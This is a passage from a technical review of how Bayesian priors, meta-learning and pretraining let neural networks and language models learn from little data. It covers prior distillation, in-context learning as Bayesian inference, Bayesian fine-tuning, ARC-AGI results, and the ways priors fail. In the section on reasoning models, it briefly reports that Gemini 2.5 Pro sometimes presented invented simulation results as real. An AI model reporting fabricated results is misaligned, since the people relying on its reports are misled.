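| Network and training text | Random start | Prior-trained start |
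|---|---|---|
| Largest network, all of the text | 19.75 | 19.66 |
| Largest network, half of the text | 23.4 | 22.7 |
| Small network, 1/32 of the text | 57.4 | 51.2 |

The first row comes from the journal article and the other two from the preprint, where McCoy and Griffiths (2023) gave 19.67 instead of 19.66 for the full text. The last row shows the largest improvement they found at any combination of network size and amount of text, which came from training on only about 270,000 words.

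These differences can be roughly converted into amounts of text. Training on all of the text instead of half lowered the ordinary network's perplexity from 23.4 to 19.75. With half the text, the prior lowered perplexity from 23.4 to 22.7, which is about 18% of that improvement on a logarithmic scale, so the prior was worth about 13% more text. With the full text, it was worth about 2% more. The prior therefore replaced very little English text, although it had replaced nine-tenths of the examples for artificial languages.

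McCoy and Griffiths expected the effect to shrink with more data. They also suggested that a network needs some English just to adapt what it has learned. The artificial languages had at most ten symbols, while the English text had 17,096 different words, so they had to replace the network's input and output layers with random ones.

The prior helped more with patterns that its primitives could express. One test compared sentences such as "The book on the chair in the room is blue" with ungrammatical versions, adding more and more phrases in the middle. The prior-trained network usually did better on long chains of phrases. On two broader grammar tests, items with this kind of repetition accounted for most of its advantage. Without them, the prior-trained network scored 73.1% on plausible sentences and the ordinary network scored 73.3%. On implausible sentences, the scores were 71.8% and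 71.3%.

In a 2025 comment, *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, Bowers argues that the simulations do not support the claim of rapid learning. Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, add that the method does not make language models much more data-efficient. The figures above support their view for English, except perhaps for small networks trained on very little text.

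Bowers and Mitchell think the networks lack a human-like bias against "impossible" languages, which break the rules that all human languages share. They review studies in which language models learned many such languages, including partly reversed English, about as easily as real ones. The models found randomly shuffled sentences harder, but such sentences have no word order to learn. A general preference for short descriptions would not answer this objection, because reversing sentences hardly lengthens the grammar.

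### Whether the network acquired the prior

Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, argue that the training gives networks useful mechanisms, such as counters, rather than a preference for simplicity. They built 5,000 artificial languages and trained some networks mostly on the simple ones and others mostly on the complex ones. If the training transferred the prior, the second group should have generalized worse. The two groups did equally well, and both did much better than networks with random starting weights.

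This comparison leaves open a partly Bayesian explanation. Both groups drew from the same 5,000 languages, so they had the same hypothesis space and differed only in how they weighted it. A few strings may have been enough to outweigh that difference.

The next experiment is harder to explain by a transferred prior. Goodale and colleagues trained networks on a single language, with only its symbols changing from round to round. A Bayesian learner whose prior contained only that language could never learn a different one. But training on strings such as abc, aabbcc and aaabbbccc helped the networks learn other languages as much as training on all 5,000 languages did. Training on languages that need neither counting nor memory for earlier symbols helped little. GRUs, a similar type of network that cannot learn to count in this way, gained nothing from the training. Goodale and colleagues did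 not look for counters inside the networks, so the evidence that the networks contain them is indirect.

McCoy and Griffiths tested the transfer by leaving primitives out of the prior. Networks trained without repetition did worse on languages that need it, as expected if they had acquired the prior. But the explanation based on mechanisms predicts this too, since training that never includes unlimited repetition wouldn't lead a network to develop a counter. Leaving out a primitive had less predictable effects on English. The network trained without synchronized parts also got worse at repeated phrases, and all the versions were equally good at exploiting repeated sentences.

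A more direct criticism came from Well, Tarshish and colleagues (August 2026) in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*. They point out that a Bayesian learner's prior remains part of every posterior it computes, whereas the prior in McCoy and Griffiths' network affects only the starting weights. Training on a new language then minimizes the ordinary prediction error, which includes no penalty for languages that are improbable under the prior.

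McCoy and Griffiths stopped this training after 6 to 15 passes through the examples. When Well and colleagues continued for 55 passes, the network overfitted, most clearly in languages where few test strings had already appeared in training. Well and colleagues question the argument that stopping early acts as a prior by keeping the weights close to their starting values. They say the mathematical result behind this argument covers only a simple kind of regression, and they see no reason why the resulting prior should match the one McCoy and Griffiths wrote.

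They also object to the scoring, because the 25 most probable strings are mostly short and a network may have seen many of them in training. For the language ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on, they checked how many a's the network could handle before it predicted the end of the string in the wrong place.

| Training strings | Most a's in any of them | Score on the 25 commonest strings | Most a's handled correctly |
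|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.68 | 51 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.84 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 1.00 | 38 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 1.00 | 45 |

Yang and Piantadosi's learner finds the exact rule from 1,000 strings, so its program works on strings of any length. The network's failures rarely affect its predictions, because only about one string in 5 million has more than 38 a's. But the failures show that the network has not learned the rule, despite its perfect score.

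I find the first row the most informative. After training on ten strings with at most four a's each, the network could count to 51, far more than memorization would allow. Yet training on 100,000 strings did not improve its counting, whereas a Bayesian learner would have become almost certain of the exact rule. A network would behave this way if its earlier training had given it an approximate counter, as Goodale and colleagues suggest. Well and colleagues ran this test on only one of the 40 networks that McCoy and Griffiths published, but the 40 differ only in their random starting points.

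McCoy and Griffiths are more cautious in their article than in its title. They conclude that the method reliably transfers the intended bias for languages like those used in training, but that its effects are less predictable for other languages. Even the claim about languages like those used in training now looks too strong. The training did transfer an inductive bias, since the network needed about a tenth as many examples as an ordinary one. But it doesn't seem to have transferred the preference for simple languages or the Bayesian way of weighing that preference against the data.

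### Adding human answers

A network trained on a written prior can then learn from real data, which may correct mistakes in the prior. In *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026) use this approach to predict how people generalize. They first train a network to imitate a Bayesian model of a task, as with a prior-fitted network, and then train it further on people's answers.

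One of their tasks was the number game, in which players guess which numbers a hidden program accepts. The researchers trained a network on 100,000 games generated from Tenenbaum's model. On new sets of numbers, the network's predictions had a correlation of 0.997 with the model's. The prior transferred almost perfectly in this test, in which the new games were of the same kind as the training games and the network's weights stayed fixed.

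They then trained it on people's answers to 178 sets of numbers, used 26 more to decide when to stop training, and tested it on another 51. The table also includes a network trained only on people's answers and two versions of the Bayesian model fitted to the same answers. The last column shows the root mean squared error, which is the typical gap between the predicted probability of a "yes" and the share of people who said yes.

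| Model | Correlation with people | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bayesian model | 0.66 | 0.302 |
| Bayesian model with a refitted prior | 0.67 | 0.301 |
| Bayesian model with a refitted prior and likelihood | 0.78 | 0.166 |
| Network trained only on invented games | 0.65 | 0.307 |
| Network trained only on people's answers | 0.54 | 0.221 |
| Network trained on both | 0.81 | 0.153 |

The network trained on both also made the best predictions in the other three tasks, which involved logical rules, simple categories and invented instructions. When the researchers compared how probable each model made the answers, the network trained only on people's answers did worst in all four tasks, by a wide margin for the logical rules and the instructions. Human answers are expensive to collect, and here the Bayesian prior made a small number of them much more useful.

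The tuned network also helps locate the Bayesian model's mistakes. Given 66 and 78, the model assigns "multiples of 6" a probability of 0.53, but most people miss this rule or find it unconvincing. Tuning greatly increased the influence of simpler ideas, such as even numbers and numbers that end in the same digit.

Refitting the prior probability of every hypothesis barely improved the predictions, even though it could have given "multiples of 6" a lower probability. Most of the improvement came from also changing the likelihood, which in the original model treats every number that fits a rule as equally probable. This suggests that Tenenbaum's model was more wrong about which numbers people expect each rule to produce than about which rules they find plausible. The better fit does not identify a particular mistake, though, because the refitted likelihood had over half a million adjustable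 numbers.

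## Pretraining as a learned prior

The networks in the last section learned priors that people had written. A language model gets its prior from learning to predict ordinary text, so nobody chooses it. Once trained, the model can still often learn a new task in context, which means learning from its input without changing its weights. Han and McClelland's models, for example, learned eight statements much faster this way than by adjusting their weights.

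This ability appears only after a lot of training. Brown and colleagues at OpenAI made it widely known in 2020 with GPT-3, which they trained on hundreds of billions of tokens. Their larger models gained more from examples than their smaller ones did. BabyLM models, trained on at most 100 million words, do not reliably learn this way. Training on huge amounts of data can therefore produce a learner that needs very little data afterward, and a natural explanation is that this training supplies a prior.

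### Recognizing a task

In 2021, Xie and colleagues proposed that in-context learning is implicit Bayesian inference. A document's hidden properties, such as its topic and format, affect all of its words, so a model that predicts the next word well has to infer them from the words so far. By the same argument as for prior-fitted networks, the best forecast is the posterior predictive distribution. The prior is how often each kind of document occurs in the training text. A prompt containing several solved examples looks like the start of a document with more of the same, so the model infers the task and continues it. They demonstrated this with small networks trained on artificial documents, each generated by one of several random processes.

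Suppose the training text contains many lists of film reviews labeled "positive" or "negative". In 999 lists out of 1,000 the labels have their usual meanings, and in the remaining list someone has swapped them. In both kinds of list, 10% of the labels are mistakes. A user now shows the model some reviews with swapped labels. Each of these labels has a probability of 0.9 in a swapped list and 0.1 in a normal one, so each review multiplies the odds that the list is swapped by 9.

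| Swapped examples seen | Probability that the list is swapped | Forecast that the next label is swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 1 | 0.9% | 11% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 16% |
| 3 | 42% | 44% |
| 4 | 87% | 79% |
| 5 | 98% | 89% |

Five examples are enough because the model can already tell praise from criticism and only has to learn which of two labelings applies. A learner with no pretraining would also have to learn what praise looks like from the same five reviews.

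Real models show a similar S-shaped curve, changing little over the first examples and then shifting rapidly. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 examples of how someone with a particular personality would answer yes/no questions. They fitted a Bayesian model with two hypotheses, the target personality and everything else. On held-out data, its predictions correlated with the language model's probabilities at 0.98 on average.

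The curve has a Bayesian shape, but this fit requires the evidence to grow more slowly than the number of examples. Exact updating on independent examples changes the log odds in proportion to the number of examples, N. In the fitted model, the change is proportional to N^(1−α), so later examples count for less than they should. If α were 0.5, doubling the change in the log odds would take four times as many examples.

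### What pretraining can and cannot save

Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, turn this account into a theory of how much data each stage needs. In their setting, every prompt comes from first choosing a type of task, then a particular function of that type, and then some noisy examples of the function. They split the average squared error of the predictions into two parts:

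error = Bayes gap + posterior variance

The *Bayes gap* is the distance between the network's predictions and those of an exact Bayesian whose prior is the true mixture of tasks. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is at most

m^(−2a/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N

Here N is the number of pretraining prompts, p is the number of examples in each prompt, and d is the number of dimensions in each example. The network learns m features, and a measures the smoothness of the function it has to approximate. A network with more features can come closer to the Bayesian predictions, which shrinks the first term, but it needs more pretraining data to keep the second term small.

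The *posterior variance* is the uncertainty that remains even for the exact Bayesian, so pretraining cannot reduce it. Part of it is uncertainty about the type of task, which shrinks exponentially, much as each review in the table multiplied the odds by 9. The rest is uncertainty about the particular function, which shrinks at the same rate as it would for a specialist who knew the type from the start.

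Pretraining a model on many types of task therefore does little harm, since a few examples are enough to identify the type it faces. This explains few-shot learning well when the new task resembles something in the pretraining data. The proof assumes this resemblance and covers a simplified network that gives every example equal attention. Wakayama and Suzuki also show that if the inputs come from a different distribution than in pretraining, the bound on the Bayes gap grows in proportion to the distance between the two distributions.

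### Memorizing tasks or learning what they have in common

On a strict reading of the Bayesian account, a model that never saw a swapped list in training would give swapping a probability of zero, and no number of examples would raise it. Whether a network is limited in this way depends on the prior it acquires. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues investigated this in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), using small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In one setting, each training sequence listed balls drawn from one urn in a fixed set, and the network had to predict the next ball.

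The researchers compared the networks with two Bayesian learners. The "memorizing" one gives prior probability only to the urns in the training set. The "generalizing" one treats every possible mixture of balls as equally likely. Suppose there were two training urns, one with 80% red balls and one with 20%, and a new urn yields 60 red balls in 100 draws. The memorizing learner favors the 80% urn by about a trillion to one, so it gives the next ball an 80% chance of being red. The generalizing learner gives it a chance of 61/102, or about 60%. The memorizing learner does better on the training urns, though, because it has only two candidates to choose between.

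Networks trained on few urns behaved like the memorizing learner, and those trained on many urns behaved like the generalizing one. At intermediate numbers, networks at first behaved more like the generalizing learner, then switched to memorizing as training continued. The same pattern appeared in linear regression and classification tasks.

Wurgaft and colleagues explain the switch by treating training as Bayesian updating, with the two strategies as the hypotheses. Networks are biased toward simple solutions, and memorizing many urns is complicated, so generalizing starts with an advantage. But memorizing predicts the training sequences slightly better, and with enough training this outweighs the bias toward simplicity. Adding urns makes memorizing more complicated, and the time before the switch grows faster than the number of urns. With three fitted parameters, this account predicts the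 networks' outputs almost perfectly throughout training.

So the variety of the pretraining tasks matters as well as the amount of data. Kemp and colleagues' model likewise learned the most about bags in general when it saw a few marbles from each of many bags. However, Wurgaft and colleagues' networks were tiny, and their tasks were far more uniform than those in ordinary text.

### Testing whether the predictions are Bayesian

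An exact Bayesian's forecasts must obey certain rules whatever the prior is, so researchers can test whether a language model behaves like one without knowing its prior. If the examples are independent draws from one source, their order must not affect the forecasts. The forecasts must also have the *martingale property*, meaning the current forecast equals the average of the forecasts the learner could make after one more observation.

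A learner's current forecast should equal the average of the forecasts it expects to make after the next observation, because if it expected a rise, it should already have raised its forecast. Suppose a learner starts out thinking all rates of heads are equally likely, then sees three heads in five tosses. It now gives heads a probability of 4/7 on the next toss. Another head would raise this to 5/8, and a tail would lower it to 4/8. The learner expects these outcomes with probabilities of 4/7 and 3/7, so the weighted average of its next forecasts is 4/7, the same as its current forecast.

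Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this by having models continue a dataset. In an experiment about a made-up disease, they gave the model 100 observations, had it generate 50 more, and repeated this 80 times. They then compared the resulting statistics with those of a true Bayesian model. According to the summary of their results in *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), modern language models violated the property on artificial coin tosses and on artificial numbers drawn from a bell curve.

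The order of evidence also affects language models' judgments. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), the models judged a defendant over three rounds of evidence. Conviction rates dropped sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence, although the order makes no difference for a Bayesian.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that these failures rule out exact Bayesian inference, but argue that what matters is how much they reduce prediction accuracy. They prove that the expected extra loss from using one ordering of the examples equals the loss of a forecast averaged over orderings, plus a penalty for not averaging. They measured this total for two Qwen2.5 models. After 256 random yes/no symbols, the 7-billion-parameter model lost 0.020 bits per symbol compared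 with an exact Bayesian, and the 14-billion-parameter model lost 0.011. The models' forecasts were closer to the Bayesian ones than to the raw frequencies, especially when the models had seen few examples.

These losses are small, but they are large compared with what an exact Bayesian still has left to gain after 256 tosses. By a standard approximation, an exact Bayesian who has seen n tosses loses about 0.72/n bits per toss compared with someone who knows the coin's true rate, which is 0.003 bits after 256 tosses. Adding this to the smaller model's loss gives a total of about 0.023 bits, which an exact Bayesian reaches after roughly 30 tosses. For the larger model the equivalent is roughly 50 tosses. Both models therefore predict well but waste most of the evidence in a long sequence.

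### How much the evidence weighs

*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much weight nine open models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, give to evidence. Each model received 64 coin tosses, either as a full record or as a count of heads and tails, and the researchers then measured how far new tosses moved its estimate. An exact Bayesian gives the old tosses the same weight as 64 new ones in either form. The nine models gave them the weight of between 20 and 53 new tosses when shown the record, and between 9 and 151 when shown the count. The largest model was no closer to 64 than the smallest.

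Suppose 48 of the 64 tosses were heads, but only 4 of the next 16 are. An exact Bayesian's estimate of the probability of heads falls from 74% to 65%. A learner that gives the old tosses the weight of 9 tosses would drop to 44%, and one that gives them the weight of 151 would stay at 70%. All three have similar estimates after the first 64 tosses, so a test of those estimates alone would not distinguish the learners.

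Li and colleagues conclude that the models keep an answer but not how much evidence supports it, so they have to reread the text to work that out. When a model first reasoned in writing, which put the counts into its own input, it gave the 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 tosses in either form.

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and found that the larger ones accumulated evidence better over a conversation, sometimes matching the exact posterior. But *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that in repeated games, Llama 3.1 70B updated by about the right amount early on and too little later.

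### Teaching a model to update

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to improve updating by training language models further. They chose a task whose exact Bayesian answer is easy to compute. A model acts as a booking assistant for a simulated user. In each of five rounds, it sees three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It recommends one and then learns which one the user prefers.

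A user can have a strong or weak preference for high or low values of each feature, or no preference. Five possibilities for each of four features make 625 combinations, and excluding the user with no preferences at all leaves 624 users. The exact Bayesian assistant starts with equal probabilities for all of them and updates after every choice. After each round, the researchers tested every assistant on 100 new sets of three flights, where guessing scores 33%. The human participants advised 48 of the 624 users.

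| Assistant | Accuracy after round 1 | Accuracy after round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian assistant | 58% | 81% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Gemma 2 9B, original | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on correct answers | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the Bayesian assistant's answers | 57% | 76% |

The original Gemma model learned nothing from four further rounds. Van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) say in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* that untrained models often fall back on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest flight.

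The researchers generated ten five-round training conversations per user, or 6,240 in all. In one version, the assistant always recommended the flight the user then chose. In the other, it made the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, which are often wrong in the early rounds. Training on the Bayesian recommendations worked better than training on the correct answers, including for Llama 3 8B (75% against 62%) and Qwen 2.5 7B (68% against 53%).

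Bayesian teaching probably helps because the assistant learns more from a limited number of conversations. The correct answer in an early round is a noisy training signal because it depends on preferences the assistant cannot know yet, while the Bayesian guess depends only on what the assistant has seen. With unlimited conversations, training on correct answers should lead to the same recommendations as training on Bayesian guesses, since prior-fitted networks learn to make Bayesian predictions from actual outcomes.

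The training also helped with tasks it had not covered. The Bayesian-trained Gemma scored 66% at recommending hotels, compared with 53% after training on correct answers and 37% for the original model. On a shopping task with real products, the three scores were 73%, 61% and 54%. Writing an exact Bayesian assistant for the shopping task would be hard because shoppers can want too many different things.

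Qiu and colleagues then had 500 people choose flights for themselves. The original models did well from the first round, since most people have predictable preferences, but did not improve. The Bayesian-trained models improved over the rounds and did better than the exact Bayesian assistant. The exact assistant's likelihood assumes that users always follow fixed preferences, but people often made choices that contradicted their stated preferences.

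In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of the trained Gemma models. The Bayesian-trained model made the same recommendation as the exact assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on correct answers. Even when the Bayesian-trained model disagreed, its mistakes were sensible, with an average probability of 52% on the exact assistant's second choice and 17% on its last.

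The researchers also trained simple decoders to read the user's preferences from the networks' internal activity. In both trained models, the decoders recovered approximate posteriors from the middle layers onward, and those from the Bayesian-trained model were closer to the exact posteriors. The model trained on correct answers contained more information about the user than it used in its recommendations. Replacing its internal representation of the user's preferences with the Bayesian-trained model's raised its agreement with the exact assistant, but not to the Bayesian-trained model's level. Bayesian teaching had therefore improved both what the model inferred about the user and how it used that information.

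### Newer models that reason in writing

The models in the flight study date from 2024 and early 2025. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested more recent ones, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. In one task, the model must identify an invented protein from eight possibilities. It receives a prior and a full description of how six experiments behave, and reports its posterior after each result.

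Without written reasoning, none of the models updated accurately. By the end, the probability they gave to the correct protein was over 30 percentage points lower than an exact Bayesian's. With reasoning, the newer models came very close to the exact posterior, and Gemma 4 31B identified proteins as well as the exact Bayesian did. The newer models' remaining mistakes were mostly arithmetic errors.

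In a harder version, the likelihoods have no exact formula and require simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but could not run one, and it sometimes reported invented results. Once it could run Python code, it wrote a suitable simulation and matched the Bayesian reference.

Filbry and colleagues also asked models for the probabilities of related future events. When they asked in separate chats, most answers were inconsistent. For example, the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. Within a single chat, Gemma 4 was inconsistent in only 1 of 30 cases. This fits Li and colleagues' conclusion that models reconstruct their beliefs from the text in their context.

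Writing out Bayes' rule and following it differs from the implicit inference that Xie and colleagues described. In the protein task, the model also receives the prior and the likelihoods, so the test is a poor measure of whether pretraining supplies good ones. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) removes part of this help by showing models up to 16 pieces of evidence about whether a scientific claim held up. On average, the evidence moved Claude Opus 5's odds toward the truth by a factor of about 1.4, the least of any model, and those of Qwen3 without reasoning by about 2.7. A larger shift is not necessarily better, because it can come from overreacting to all evidence.

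*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar and Torre, 2026) found that extended reasoning greatly improved the conclusions drawn from evidence but only modestly improved the choice of what evidence to gather.

### Puzzles with a few examples each

ARC-AGI, a series of tests devised by the researcher François Chollet, requires learning new rules from very little data. In the first two versions, each puzzle has a different rule for turning one colored grid into another. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, before and after the change, and has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

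Scores on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, rose sharply in 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams scored above 85% on the hidden puzzles in the 2026 contest, whose results came out on December 4. The best system, by Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it ran offline and won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

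*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. It uses a pretrained language model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to fit the contest's hardware. Several agents write programs that might be the hidden rule, test them on the examples and revise them. This resembles the program search in Yang and Piantadosi's learner, except that a pretrained model proposes the programs. The system had twelve hours on four graphics chips for the contest's 240 hidden puzzles, or at most twelve minutes of one chip's time per puzzle.

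Two systems that were not pretrained on general text show what other sources of knowledge can achieve. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a program search that uses no neural network and is guided by hand-written knowledge of things like objects and patterns. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* (Vakde) reports on a small transformer trained from scratch on about a thousand ARC puzzles, including the examples in the test puzzles.

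| System | Source of prior knowledge | ARC-AGI-2 score | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case and Danger | Hand-written | 13.33% | 30 processor-seconds per puzzle, costing $0.000035 |
| Vakde | About 1,000 ARC puzzles | 7% | 1.5 hours on one graphics card for the whole ARC-AGI-1 run |
| Frieder | A pretrained language model | 87.22% | Twelve hours on four graphics chips for the whole test |

The scores come from different sets of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and Frieder's system used far more computation per puzzle, so pretraining does not explain the whole difference. Vakde's network did much better on the easier ARC-AGI-1, scoring 44%. Combining Case and Danger's search with the network that won in 2025 gave 31.53%, more than either alone.

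ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games that have no stated rules or goal, so the player has to discover both by acting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in September, at a cost of $26,000. This was in the standard setup, where the model carries forward only the notes it selects. With an adapter specific to OpenAI's models, it scored 99.9%, according to an EconoTimes report of October 2026.

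Memory probably explains a good part of the difference. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tripled its score when it could keep its previous reasoning and condense it as the game went on. Frieder's agents similarly save confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses in files. They scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard in nine hours on one graphics card, without training their weights on the test games.

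ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots each system's score against its cost per task, on the grounds that intelligence includes solving problems efficiently. This cost covers running a model on the puzzles but not the text used to pretrain it, which for frontier models is tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

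## What happens when the prior is wrong

A prior reduces the data a learner needs only if it suits the problem, whether a researcher wrote it down or a language model learned it from trillions of tokens. Priors can fail in several ways, and more data corrects some of these failures much better than others.

| Failure | Does more data repair it? |
|---|---|
| The learner is confident and mistaken | Yes, but the cost grows with about the square of its confidence |
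| The prior gives the truth zero probability | No |
| The prior is too vague | Usually, though not always when the hypothesis space is infinite |
| Misspecification: the hypothesis space leaves out the true process | At best, the learner finds the closest available hypothesis |

### Confident and mistaken

Suppose a coin lands heads 80% of the time, and a learner starts with a guess of 30% and a prior strength of 10 imaginary tosses. The error formula for coins gives these mean squared errors:

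| Real tosses | Error with the wrong prior | Error of the raw frequency | Tosses wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.115 | 0.032 | 3.6 |
| 50 | 0.0092 | 0.0032 | 33 |
| 500 | 0.00040 | 0.00032 | 104 |

The last column expresses the extra error as a number of tosses. After 50 tosses, this learner is only as accurate as the raw frequency is after about 17, so the wrong prior cancels the benefit of about 33 tosses.

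The waste never exceeds about 136 tosses, however long the learner watches. For a prior of strength s whose guess is off by d, the limit is

s²d² / [θ(1 − θ)] − 2s

where θ is the true rate. A hundred wasted tosses matter a great deal to a learner with 200 and hardly at all to one with a million. But because s is squared, a learner with the same bad guess and a strength of 100 would eventually waste more than 15,000 tosses.

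### Ruling out the truth

Suppose the learner considers only two hypotheses, that the coin is fair and that it lands heads 80% of the time. If the second is true, each toss multiplies the odds in its favor by about 1.21 on average. A learner that gave it a prior probability of one in a million needs about 72 tosses to reach even odds. With a prior of one in a trillion, it needs about 143. If the prior is zero, no number of tosses can raise it, because zero times any likelihood is still zero.

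Giving the truth a tiny prior probability is far better than giving it none. A learner that has ruled out the truth may become confident in a wrong answer. Suppose it assumes that no coin favors heads, so it considers only rates of heads up to 50%. After 400 heads in 500 tosses, it will estimate the rate at 49.8% and be almost certain that it is above 49%. More tosses with the same share of heads only bring the estimate closer to 50%.

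### Too vague

A prior spread over a very wide range can imply strong predictions even though it looks noncommittal. Statisticians often describe a probability p by its log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 for a fair coin. A bell curve prior on a coin's log odds, with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, implies a 65% probability that the coin lands the same way more than 99% of the time. Observing just one head and one tail reduces that probability to about 2%.

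Vague priors do more harm when a learner compares models. Suppose pupils taught by a new method score 3 points higher than others, with a standard error of 1 point. One model assumes the method has no effect, and the other allows an effect of any size, with a bell-curve prior centered on zero. The two models start out equally probable.

| Standard deviation of the prior | Estimated effect, if there is one | Odds after the trial |
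|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 2.7 points | 18 to 1 for an effect |
| 100 points | 3.0 points | 1.1 to 1 against |
| 1,000 points | 3.0 points | 11 to 1 against |

By the usual significance test, a difference this large would occur by chance less than 0.3% of the time. But a prior that spreads its probability over effects of hundreds of points gives very little probability to a result near 3, so the comparison favors the simpler model. This is called the Jeffreys–Lindley effect, and it works like the size principle, which favors a narrow hypothesis that fits the data over a broad one. The width of the prior barely changes the estimated effect, but it determines which model the learner believes.

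If the prior is infinitely wide, Bayesian model comparison favors the simpler model whatever the data are. Such a prior is called improper because its total probability is infinite. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) avoid an improper prior in their experiments, citing the known problems with comparing models under such priors.

More data corrects the comparison if the prior's width is finite and the effect is real. With four times as many pupils and the same 3-point difference, even the widest prior in the table gives odds of about 33,000 to 1 in favor of an effect.

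### When priors wash out

Statisticians say a prior "washes out" when there is enough data that it has little effect on the posterior. Several theorems guarantee different versions of this under different conditions.

Blackwell and Dubins proved in 1962 that learners with different priors come to agree as they see the same data, provided they agree beforehand on which events have probability zero. Under that condition, each learner's own prior gives probability 1 to their forecasts of the whole future converging. For example, suppose two learners start with guesses of 30% and 80% for a coin, each with a strength of 10. After n tosses their estimates differ by 5/(n + 10), which is 0.33 after five tosses and 0.01 after 500, whatever the results. Learners can still converge on a wrong answer. If the coin's true rate is above 50% but both learners exclude rates that high, they will agree more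 and more closely on 50%.

*In-Context Parametric Inference* (Mittal, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a line of results that began with Doob in 1949. Under certain conditions, including that the hypothesis space contains the true model, the posterior concentrates around the true value as data accumulate, and the prior becomes irrelevant. Doob's theorem allows exceptions, which are true values around which the posterior may not concentrate, as long as the prior gives them a total probability of zero. The learner's certainty that the truth is not one of these exceptions therefore comes from the prior itself.

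By the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the posterior approaches a bell curve as data accumulate. The curve is centered on the estimate that the data alone would give, and its width also depends only on the data. For a coin with probability θ of heads, the center is the share of heads in n flips and the variance is θ(1 − θ)/n. The theorem requires a fixed, finite number of unknown quantities and a likelihood that changes smoothly with them. Different values of these quantities must predict different data. The true value must lie inside the hypothesis space, not on its edge, and the prior must be continuous and above zero near that value.

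The prior's effect becomes negligible with enough data because its pull on the posterior's center shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the posterior's width shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. With the mistaken 30% guess, the center is off by 1.4 standard deviations after 50 tosses, by 0.5 after 500 and by 0.2 after 5,000.

Large neural networks do not meet these conditions. Many settings of the weights give exactly the same predictions, and a network can have more weights than training examples. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the influence of a network's inductive bias will fade as data accumulate.

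### Infinite hypothesis spaces

With infinitely many unknown quantities, a learner can update correctly, have the truth in its hypothesis space and still settle on a wrong answer. In *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, Diaconis and Freedman (1986) gave examples they called "fairly natural", which involve estimating the center of a distribution of unknown shape.

Suppose each measurement is the true center plus a random error, and the learner has one prior for the center and another for the shape of the error distribution. For the shape, it uses a Dirichlet prior, a standard choice that spreads probability over all distributions around a reference curve. Here the reference is the Cauchy curve, which resembles a bell curve but makes large errors much more common. This prior can approximate any shape, but the distributions it generates consist of isolated spikes. As a result, when no two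 measurements are equal, the posterior for the center is the same as if the learner had assumed that the errors followed the Cauchy curve.

A simplified case shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the true center is 0, and every error is close to either −10 or +10, with equal probability. The Cauchy curve gives an error of size d a density proportional to 1/(1 + d²). Now take one measurement from each side:

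- If the center is 0, both errors have size 10, and the likelihood is proportional to 1/101 × 1/101, or 1/10,201.
- If the center is 10, one error is about 0 and the other about 20, so the likelihood is proportional to 1 × 1/401.

Each such pair favors the wrong center by a factor of about 25. A center of −10 fits just as well, so the posterior jumps between the two wrong centers, depending on which side has produced more measurements so far. More data makes the learner more certain that the center is not 0.

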